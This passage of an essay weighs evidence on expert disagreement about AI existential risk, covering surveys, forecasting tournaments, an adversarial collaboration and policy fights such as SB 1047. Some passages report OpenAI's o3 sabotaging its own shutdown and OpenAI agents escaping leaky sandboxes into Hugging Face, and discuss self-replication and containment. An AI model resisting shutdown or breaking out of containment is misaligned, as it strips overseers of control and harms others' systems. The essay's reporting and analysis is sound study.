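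The analogy fails because climate scientists agree, so a dissenter who makes their field look evenly split misleads the public. AI researchers are divided, and a dissenter who makes that visible is describing the field accurately. In AI Impacts' latest survey, researchers split about evenly over whether the chance of extinction or a similar outcome is at least 10%. They were also forecasting an unprecedented event, whereas the climate scientists in the experiment were explaining something that is already happening. Even if every AI researcher put the probability of catastrophe at 5%, they would agree both that it is possible and that it is unlikely.

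Another difference is that the American public may already be more worried than the experts. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, compared 400 registered voters with 120 authors from leading machine-learning conferences. On average, the voters rated 18 kinds of AI risk as more likely and more damaging than the experts did, and more of them wanted to slow AI development. Only 1.5% of the 8,000 experts invited took part, so the size of the gap is uncertain. If the gap is real, telling the public accurately what AI researchers believe could reduce concern, whereas telling them accurately what climate scientists believe would usually increase it.

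This may be why the appeal to expert opinion did so badly in the AI Impacts poll. A reader of Grace's post pointed out that the argument gave 5% as an example of the "substantial credence" experts place on extinction. Participants' mean estimate was 24%, so many of them were learning that experts were less worried than they were. Lowering their estimates would then suggest that they trusted the experts. Repeating the poll with 5% for some participants and 30% for others would test this. If people moved toward whichever number they saw, the poor result would be due to the number rather than to distrust of experts.

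### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of a named practitioner dismissing AI risk. The AI Impacts poll tested counterarguments without attributing them to a famous person, and the climate experiment varied how many scientists agreed but not how rudely they disagreed. There is therefore no direct experimental evidence that remarks like LeCun's have made the public complacent, or that they are harmless.

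The experiment would not be hard to design. Every participant would first read the same short argument for AI risk. The first group would read nothing more. The second would also read that LeCun considers the risk very low, along with his reasons, and the third would read the same conclusion with an insult in place of the reasons. The fourth would read the third group's text attributed to an unnamed engineer. Participants could then estimate the risk and say whether they would discuss it with a colleague or support research on it. Comparing the second and third groups would show the effect of dismissal beyond that of ordinary skepticism, and comparing the third and fourth would show how much LeCun's name matters.

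The sample would need to be large but not unusually so. If answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of about one point, an 80% chance of detecting a 0.25-point effect, the size Hoes and Gilardi found for their headlines, would require about 250 people per group. The difference between the effects of an insult and a reasoned denial might be only half as large, which would require about 1,000 people per group. Four such groups would total about 4,000 people, still fewer than in Study 3.

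An experiment on the public can't show whether a worried engineer keeps quiet after a famous colleague laughs at the subject. The participants would have to be researchers, and the experiment would have to measure something they do, such as agreeing to sign a statement that their colleagues will see. Researchers would be harder to recruit, since most of them ignore survey invitations, and many would already know LeCun's opinion.

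## Forecasting tournaments and structured debates

People who reject an argument after seeing a headline about it may never have understood it, and they have little reason to listen to a critic who has just insulted them. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, has twice given people who disagree about AI risk weeks or months to explain their reasons to one another. If the two sides disagreed mainly because of misunderstanding and rudeness, these projects should have brought them much closer together.

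### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters or specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered up to 172 questions, discussed their answers and had incentives to share persuasive arguments.

The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years, so they differed mostly about the longer term.

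In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. Ideal reasoners would have treated the other group's estimate as evidence and moved toward it. Karger and colleagues think participants more likely looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, which is easier when nobody will know the answer for decades. They note that the people most convinced of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the near future. The same explanation could apply to superforecasters, who also had little reason to fear embarrassment over a forecast for 2100.

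The participants most convinced of AI risk also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. Under pluralistic ignorance, worried people would instead underestimate how many others agreed with them. The result may not carry over to workplaces, where speaking up can affect a career, but it is one of the few direct measurements of what worried people think others believe.

Some readers thought the participants had not engaged with one another enough. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues quote Scott Alexander's suggestion that many participants had not really encountered the arguments about extinction before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also working on a dozen other questions. One participant, Peter McCluskey, admitted that he had spent so much time on LessWrong, a web forum where many people worry about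 AI, that he had mostly forgotten that some smart people considered recent advances hype. He was not ready to explain why he disagreed with them.

### An adversarial collaboration about AI

The institute tested this complaint in April and May 2023 with a smaller, more intensive project that recruited 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organizers expected each of them to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some members of this group. A version of the study appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

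Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The term covered only human extinction or a collapse so severe that, for at least a million years, the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million.

The project gave the skeptics an unusually good chance to be persuaded. Before the discussion began, they read a series of essays by Karnofsky, who by then took the danger seriously. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped into a few forum discussions that had become combative. Most of the skeptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts, including one from DeepMind. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project,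 and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Skeptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about five percentage points, or a fifth, and almost all of the change came from the concerned group. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because of policy responses to AI, at a time when GPT-4 had just come out and governments were starting to react. Only one cited a better understanding of a relevant fact, how often other species died out after humans arose. Excluding one skeptic who corrected a typing error, five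 skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. Their mean fell while their median rose, so they did not clearly move in either direction.

Estimates varied within both groups. At the start, the most worried skeptic gave 3% and the least worried member of the concerned group gave 4%. Among the skeptics, the highest estimate was 30 million times the lowest.

The strict definition of catastrophe explains some, but not most, of the gap. The median skeptic gave a 1% probability of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, while the median concerned participant gave 32%.

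### What would change their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the cause. Both groups could summarize the other's arguments well, and they still disagreed.

The participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that might happen by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 cruxes and considered four in depth. For each of the four, they estimated how likely the event was and how they would rate the risk if it happened.

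A good crux has to be reasonably likely as well as important. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance of some reassuring discovery by 2030. If the discovery comes, her estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate rises to 29.7%. This question is between 5 and 10% as informative as an oracle who could reveal whether AI will cause a catastrophe. At least half of the people in each group had a crux at least that informative.

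One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar organization would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. The skeptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would worry them more. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress went by without one. For the median pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer should on average narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of only about 5%.

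Some evidence of this kind has since appeared. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in Palisade's experiments, and the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Neither event met every condition in the crux, so neither clearly settles it. But both are much closer to what the skeptics asked for than anything available in 2023. Surveying the same 11 people again would show whether they respond to evidence as they said they would.

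Most of the other cruxes mattered to only one group, so settling one could leave the other group unmoved. The concerned participants' best questions were about alignment and alignment research, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. AI's near-term economic effects and its progress in many skills were weak cruxes for both groups, although much of the public argument is about whether AI is overhyped.

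Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would be more likely to take such a change as a sign of important new information than to defer to their peers to fit in. In the same way, a famous practitioner's dismissal could affect even careful people who respect him, because his continued lack of worry would suggest that he had seen nothing alarming. He could convey that lack of worry just as well without an insult.

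### Agreement over a thousand years

Both groups expected powerful AI to arrive. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups disagreed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The skeptics' median estimate was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045.

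The median skeptic gave a 30% chance that AI would have at least one of several severe effects within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. These effects included extinction, the loss of half the human population and a large fall in human well-being. The longer period and the wider range of harms both raised the skeptics' figure, but the comparison can't show which mattered more.

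Rosenberg and colleagues identified four main disagreements about the long term: how soon AI will far surpass people in every relevant domain, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. They also found more general differences in worldview underlying these disagreements. The skeptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust arguments with many steps.

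Both starting points are reasonable, and there is no obvious way to decide which fits AI better. A long argument can fail at any step, but reasoning from past experience can also go wrong when something new appears.

Personality could also have played a part. The skeptics met more deadlines and answered more emails, which may mean they were more conscientious, and some early reviewers of the study guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. The study had only 22 participants, so this is little more than speculation. Most of the skeptics were also experienced forecasters who had just completed a long tournament, so they could be expected to finish tasks on time.

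Despite their label, these skeptics took AI risk seriously, unlike people who call it nonsense. Many considered their own estimates worryingly high. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policymakers to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying. Two people could therefore differ 200-fold in their p(doom) and still support similar precautions.

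### What the failure to agree says about rudeness

Scholars who work with their opponents often change their minds only a little. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of researchers who had taken part in such projects reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and about 41% said it was complicated. Some said that each theory had developed a little, or that they now knew when each one held. People who disagree about what AI will do by 2100 can't run an experiment together to test it, as scientific collaborators often can.

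The participants in the AI project argued politely for eight weeks, and about four-fifths of the gap remained, so rudeness can't be the main reason they disagreed. Years of earlier insults are also an unlikely explanation, at least for the superforecasters. If Alexander was right that many of them had barely encountered the argument before 2022, they hadn't had time to become bitter about it.

The study can't show that rudeness is harmless, because it had no comparison group in which people mocked one another. The organizers also chose people with strong opinions who seemed likely to cooperate. Most of the skeptics were generalists rather than machine-learning practitioners, with no careers in AI to protect. The results are therefore evidence about why informed people disagree, but they provide little evidence about whether ridicule keeps a student out of safety research or stops an engineer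 from speaking.

In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that people in congressional hearings and policy workshops assume these risks are large enough to matter but rarely state that assumption. Polite discussion also improved the arguments by making participants state their starting beliefs and say what would change them. Outsiders can now see that the two groups agreed about the arrival of powerful AI but disagreed about what would follow. Years of exchanges about hype had obscured this.

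### Looking for common ground

*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI's effects will unfold over decades, while *AI 2027* describes superintelligence arriving within a few years. In November 2025, the two writing teams tried a different method. They published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk* of claims they both already accepted, and did not try to bring their forecasts closer together.

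They agreed that AI will behave at least like a normal technology until somebody develops strong AGI, and that strong AGI developed and deployed in the near future would not be a normal technology. They thought most existing benchmarks would probably stop being useful soon because AI would score close to the maximum, though it might still fail at mundane tasks. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved and that people should not let current AI systems make important decisions or control critical infrastructure. They supported transparency, audits and more government expertise on AI. They thought a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

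The conditional claims are the most useful part because they reduce much of the dispute to a question of timing. Narayanan and Kapoor can agree with the *AI 2027* team that today's AI is normal and that strong AGI would be abnormal, while disagreeing about whether strong AGI is near. A government can prepare for both possibilities. METR's later examination of Anthropic's internal data gave outsiders some of the visibility that both teams wanted, though it depended on the company's cooperation.

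A statement like this leaves out whatever its signatories couldn't agree on, so it can't show how far apart they remain. This one also involved two small teams that were willing to talk. But it produced shared recommendations within months. The adversarial collaboration had a different aim and resulted in a very precise description of a disagreement.

### Whose forecasts have held up

By late 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the four AI results that occurred. Three were scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems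 achieved in July 2025.

| Result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. They had predicted the Olympiad gold for 2035, while the experts had predicted it for 2030. Together, the four results may not favor the experts' view of AI progress by much more than one typical result does, about 3 to 1, because all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. Multiplying the ratios in the table gives about 65 to 1, but this treats the results as independent evidence.

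Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, though they had underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected slower change than the experts did, which made them less accurate about AI but more accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture.

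Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. These rules were hard to beat because many questions were about slow changes or unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecaster can therefore earn a good general record by expecting little change and still be badly wrong about a quickly changing field.

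The institute's newer expert panel has so far repeated the tournament's mistake. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. If that probability were spread evenly over the period, the first year would account for only about 4%. OpenAI reported its Navier–Stokes proof within a year, so if the proof holds up and counts as a solution, the event came much sooner than most of the panel expected.

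In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader noted that the relevant set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five of them. Earlier models had together solved three different problems, though none had solved more than one. The forecast was clearly too low, but five problems are little evidence for a general conclusion.

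Another forecast began to look too low while the survey was still open. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panelists predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5. On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results at 3.1 hours.

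The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also shows that opinions had shifted since the summer of 2025. Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.20 points to 8.06 and the superforecasters' by 0.39 points to 7.89. Nine months of events may have changed their views more than months of debate did in 2022 and 2023, although this question was about AI's impact rather than its danger.

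The panel's timeline for AGI remained long. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters gave 2047. The definition was demanding because it required a commercial system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that person's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

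People who expected very fast progress have been wrong too. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organization, graded the 2025 predictions in its scenario *AI 2027* and found that, on the measures it could quantify, progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, a development that the scenario placed two years away would take about three. The team had an incentive to grade its own predictions leniently, which makes the result more believable.

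On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's forecast dates for general AI also moved later during 2025. Its main question requires robotic skill as well as intellectual ability, because the system must assemble a complicated model car. A later date might therefore reflect doubts about robots rather than language models.

These errors conflict less than they seem to, because most of the forecasts that proved too slow were about tests with clear answers, where AI has improved fastest. *AI 2027* also depended on AI quickly becoming useful in real research and the wider economy, which is harder. The record so far counts against confident forecasts of slow progress on benchmarks and the very fast timetable of *AI 2027*. METR later found that progress at Anthropic had sped up, and this faster progress could still bring events closer to the scenario.

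### Why accuracy about benchmarks doesn't settle the risk

An existential catastrophe from powerful AI requires two steps. Somebody must build powerful AI, and it must then cause the catastrophe. In the adversarial collaboration, the skeptics put the probability of the first step by 2100 at 90% and of both steps at 0.12%, which implies a probability of about 0.13% for the second step if the first occurs (0.12 ÷ 0.9). The concerned group's estimates of 88% and 20% imply about 23% (20 ÷ 0.88). If the skeptics became certain that powerful AI would arrive this century, their estimate of catastrophe would rise only from 0.12% to 0.13%. Almost all of the disagreement is therefore about the second step, which benchmarks hardly measure.

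This calculation leaves out timing. If AI improves faster than expected, people have less time to solve alignment or pass laws, and the second step becomes more likely. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports conditional forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel made in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

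So evidence of rapid progress should make people more worried, and someone who was badly surprised by Olympiad gold has some reason to raise their estimate of the risk. But even in the fast scenario, the median expert thought catastrophe was unlikely. Panelists disagreed about the partly political question of whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a catastrophe.

Superforecasters and experts agreed much more about smaller disasters. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave 62%, and the public gave 35%. Superforecasters are therefore not optimistic about AI in general, and their low estimates for extinction probably reflect how much has to go wrong before everyone dies.

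The tournament data also allow a direct test of whether better forecasters understand the long-term danger better. If they did, the most accurate participants should have leaned toward high or low estimates of risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and views on long-term risks, and none was statistically significant. Safety researchers and skeptics therefore can't show whether the superforecasters' p(doom) is too low by citing their poor forecasts of AI benchmark results or their reputation for accuracy.

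The passage of time will not settle the question soon either, because reaching the end of 2030 without an existential catastrophe would be only very slight evidence for the skeptics. If the concerned group's 20% risk were spread evenly from 2023 to 2100, that group would put the chance of surviving through 2030 at about 98%, while the skeptics would put it above 99.9%. Survival would count for somewhat more if the concerned group expects most of the danger to come early.

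Evidence about the steps between capability and catastrophe would be more useful, such as whether capable systems pursue harmful goals outside experiments and how quickly people contain those systems. Most of the adversarial collaboration's questions resolve in 2030, as does the tournament's next group of questions. One of the tournament's questions is whether Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%.

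## Public disputes and policy decisions since 2015

If public dismissal of AI risk delays precautions, government decisions since 2015 should show some sign of it. Timing alone is weak evidence, because officials can reject a law for an unrelated reason shortly after a practitioner ridicules a risk. It helps to know whether the officials cited the practitioner and whether something else explains their decision.

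### Mars, 2015

Ng made his remark about overpopulation on Mars at a technology conference in March 2015 to explain why he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil. Later that year he told an interviewer that talk of killer robots distracted people from a more urgent subject, the jobs machines would take.

Work on the risk grew anyway. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, awarded about $7 million, most of it from Elon Musk, to 37 projects on keeping AI safe and beneficial. Dario Amodei, who had been one of Ng's researchers at Baidu, had moved to Google by June 2016 and was a lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which helped make safety a normal subject for machine-learning papers. Ng's joke evidently didn't deter Amodei, but nobody knows how many other people it deterred.

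Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analyzed 30 years of New York Times articles for *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They found that fear of losing control of AI had become more common in recent years, although coverage overall was still more optimistic than pessimistic.

Expert doubt had a visible effect only in government. In October 2016 the Obama White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". The report endorsed the view of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. But many researchers who worried about AI risk also accepted that forecast at the time, and ridicule played no visible part in the reasoning. The report also concluded that the right near-term policies would be almost the same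 whether or not the fears were justified.

### Etzioni's survey, 2016

A month earlier Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, had published an article in *MIT Technology Review* headlined "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity". He had asked 193 fellows of the AAAI when they thought anyone would achieve superintelligence. Of the 80 who answered, none chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni combined the last two groups and concluded that 92.5% considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon.

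Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale University, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that November. Etzioni's survey had asked when superintelligence would arrive, but his headline was about whether it would be dangerous. Russell had taken the survey and answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted him as evidence that experts were not worried, although he was one of the people in the field best known for worrying about AI risk.

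Etzioni responded, and apologized for printing the anonymous comparison of Bostrom to Donald Trump. In 2020 he published an article on which developments should count as early warnings that human-level AI was approaching, such as an AI that can formulate its own learning problems, which is close to naming cruxes. His critics may not have prompted that article, but the dispute clearly didn't end the conversation. His earlier article, which was inaccurate and partly insulting, drew a correction within about six weeks from people who might not otherwise have written one. But the correction may not have reached as many readers as the headline, which is the part an official in a hurry would have seen.

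### The Munk Debate, 2023

On 22 June 2023, about three weeks after the extinction statement, LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell debated Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark in Toronto. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. The share of the audience that agreed fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterward, so the skeptics won under the usual rule that the side that gains votes wins.

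A change of three points is tiny, and because two-thirds of the audience was already in favor, opinion had more room to move toward the skeptics than away from them. The vote also provides little evidence about dismissal, because LeCun and Mitchell gave reasons throughout the evening. Mitchell thought the catastrophe scenarios were speculative and drew attention away from existing harms, and LeCun argued that engineers would build safe objectives into their machines.

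Policy became stronger in the following months. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Two days later, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration recognizing that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Governments were responding to ChatGPT and to the warnings of that spring, so the debate doesn't deserve credit for these measures. Still, governments did the most about AI risk in the same year that LeCun was most prominent as a critic of the idea.

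### SB 1047, 2024

California's Senate Bill 1047 provides better evidence that skeptical scientists can weaken a policy. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that caused $500 million in damage. Both houses of the legislature passed it in August 2024.

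Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill. LeCun, Ng and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist known for her work on image recognition, opposed it for different reasons. LeCun wrote on X that such regulation rested on an "illusion" of existential risk. He said that "delusional think-tanks" were promoting this idea and that most researchers considered it nonsense or premature. AI Impacts' surveys do not support his claim about most researchers. Ng argued that governments should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Li, in an article for Fortune, called the bill well-meaning but argued that it would discourage companies from sharing open models, which universities and small firms depend on.

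Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House of Representatives, cited Li's opposition when she came out against the bill that August. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected that the bill focused on hypothetical existential risks but neglected demonstrable harms.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He wrote in his veto message that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a risky setting. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Earlier that month he had talked about distinguishing demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones, and had said he worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers, a concern Li had also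 raised. He then asked Li and other academics to help design better rules. Exactly a year after the veto he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents.

Practitioners' opposition therefore probably contributed to a year's delay and a weaker law, but OpenAI, Meta, Google and several investors also fought the bill, and eight of California's Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto it. The scientist whom politicians cited had made a reasoned objection to the bill's design. Newsom didn't repeat LeCun's claim that the danger was an illusion, and he would probably have acted the same way if LeCun had never posted his remark about delusional think-tanks.

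### The warnings of 2026

The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, the same month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Congress passed no law in response to either, but attention rose sharply on 8 September, when Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic.

Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) describes him as a 27-year-old who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years. His post received more than 24 million views in about two days. He wrote that executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear when he talks to them. If so, they may be censoring themselves in public. He didn't blame skeptics for this, but people who want to sound sensible would be vulnerable to ridicule. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him within hours. Hubinger put the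 chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes his view that even "an extra year or two" of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, the premise Noah Smith rejects. Altman agreed and said that OpenAI would put off going public until 2027 because of safety concerns, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026). That decision probably hurt OpenAI, so it is better evidence of sincerity than a signature.

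More than ten years of jokes about killer robots had not prevented these events, and the people who had laughed at the subject still did. People in the industry seem to have spoken up in 2026 mainly because the models had become much more capable and had started to break into other people's computers.

### How skeptics answered Coxon

Gary Marcus at first took Coxon fairly seriously. According to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, Marcus thought him to be exaggerating what AI would do soon, but called Coxon's account of how the companies think "disconcerting (and plausible)".

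By 10 September Coxon was on cable news, and Marcus (2026) wrote of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. Marcus still defended Coxon against people who were lying about how long he had worked at Anthropic or calling him a Democratic operative. He also gave reasons for his disbelief, arguing that even if a superintelligent machine wanted to take over, somebody would have to explain how it could kill every human being. He said he had never seen a sophisticated attempt to do so, and he found that part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book weak and unconvincing. The phrase about fantasies is dismissive but the rest of the essay isn't, so a reader who saw only the title would learn much less than one who read the whole essay.

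Marcus also thinks that ten years of such warnings have made the leading companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more whenever someone says that AI could kill everybody. The science writer Philip Ball makes a related complaint in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), that the industry itself has imposed the extinction story.

Marcus still favored regulation. On 5 October he told Fox Business that AI would cost human lives and that the White House's reliance on companies to police themselves was not enough (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). Newport, who calls superintelligence a fairy tale, also wants intervention against the companies. Lawmakers who followed these two critics of the extinction story would have passed stricter rules than the ones they had.

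Some people who study the risk for governments criticized the alarm. At an event in New York during the UN General Assembly, AFP asked members of the UN's International Scientific Panel on AI about Coxon's statements. Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". The journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa complained that people talk about AI risk as if everyone will die or else nothing matters. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, wanted a calm discussion that separates what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate. The problem with shouting, he said, is that "someone else can also shout very loudly". Bengio is among the most worried of the famous researchers, so his complaint shows that people can object to apocalyptic language without dismissing the risk.

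### Rival readings of the Hugging Face intrusion

LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about the July intrusion. In Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he says the agents did exactly what OpenAI had asked, and that the sandboxes (isolated test environments) were leaky and "horribly designed". He considers such incidents totally preventable. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said OpenAI's management was responsible. Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo* notes that the two men disagree about what to do next, although they agree about what went wrong.

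Newport compares the experiment to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the interstate, hoping that one wins a navigation contest. He expects more "cyber mayhem" if the companies continue as they are, but not extinction. Amodei saw the experiment as the start of something worse, and wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

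| Person | What went wrong in July | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | OpenAI built its test environments badly | Better engineering, and no talk of extinction |
| Bessent | OpenAI's managers failed | The company should answer for it |
| Newport | A company obsessed with superintelligence took reckless risks | Outside intervention |
| Amodei | Agents are becoming more capable faster than safeguards improve | Slower development |

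These readings conflict less than the argument's tone suggests. LeCun's description of the agents could have come from Russell, whose coffee robot also does what its designers asked in a way they never wanted. Bad engineering can also be dangerous. LeCun added that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, and Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher had just given this as one of the main reasons AI might do great harm. I don't find it reassuring if the companies building the most capable agents can't build a secure sandbox.

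LeCun's point is a good argument against treating the intrusion as proof that AI is uncontrollable. One company failed to contain its agents, and a better sandbox might have held them. The main question is whether engineers will improve containment faster than agents improve at escaping. LeCun will look right if well-built sandboxes keep holding as models advance, but not if careful companies suffer more escapes. Amodei's forecast can also be proved wrong, because he gave it a deadline in 2027.

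### LeCun, Amodei and regulatory capture

LeCun spent much of the same interview talking about the people who disagree with him. He called Amodei "deluded" and "crazy", and effective altruism "super toxic". He said its followers in AI companies are paranoid and make bad decisions as a result. He noted that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy. Amodei denies being an effective altruist. None of LeCun's remarks about his opponents would help a listener judge whether AI is dangerous, so they are dismissal in the strict sense, even though he had just given an argument about sandboxes.

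LeCun also alleged regulatory capture, in which dominant companies shape the rules to their own advantage. According to *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026), this worries him more than extinction does, because it could shut out smaller competitors. Perfil adds that LeCun called Amodei both honest and crazy. If Amodei is honest, he is not using fear as a trick, so the allegation must concern the effect of the rules he wants. LeCun has an interest of his own, since his new company, AMI Labs, is developing a type of AI that he expects to replace language models.

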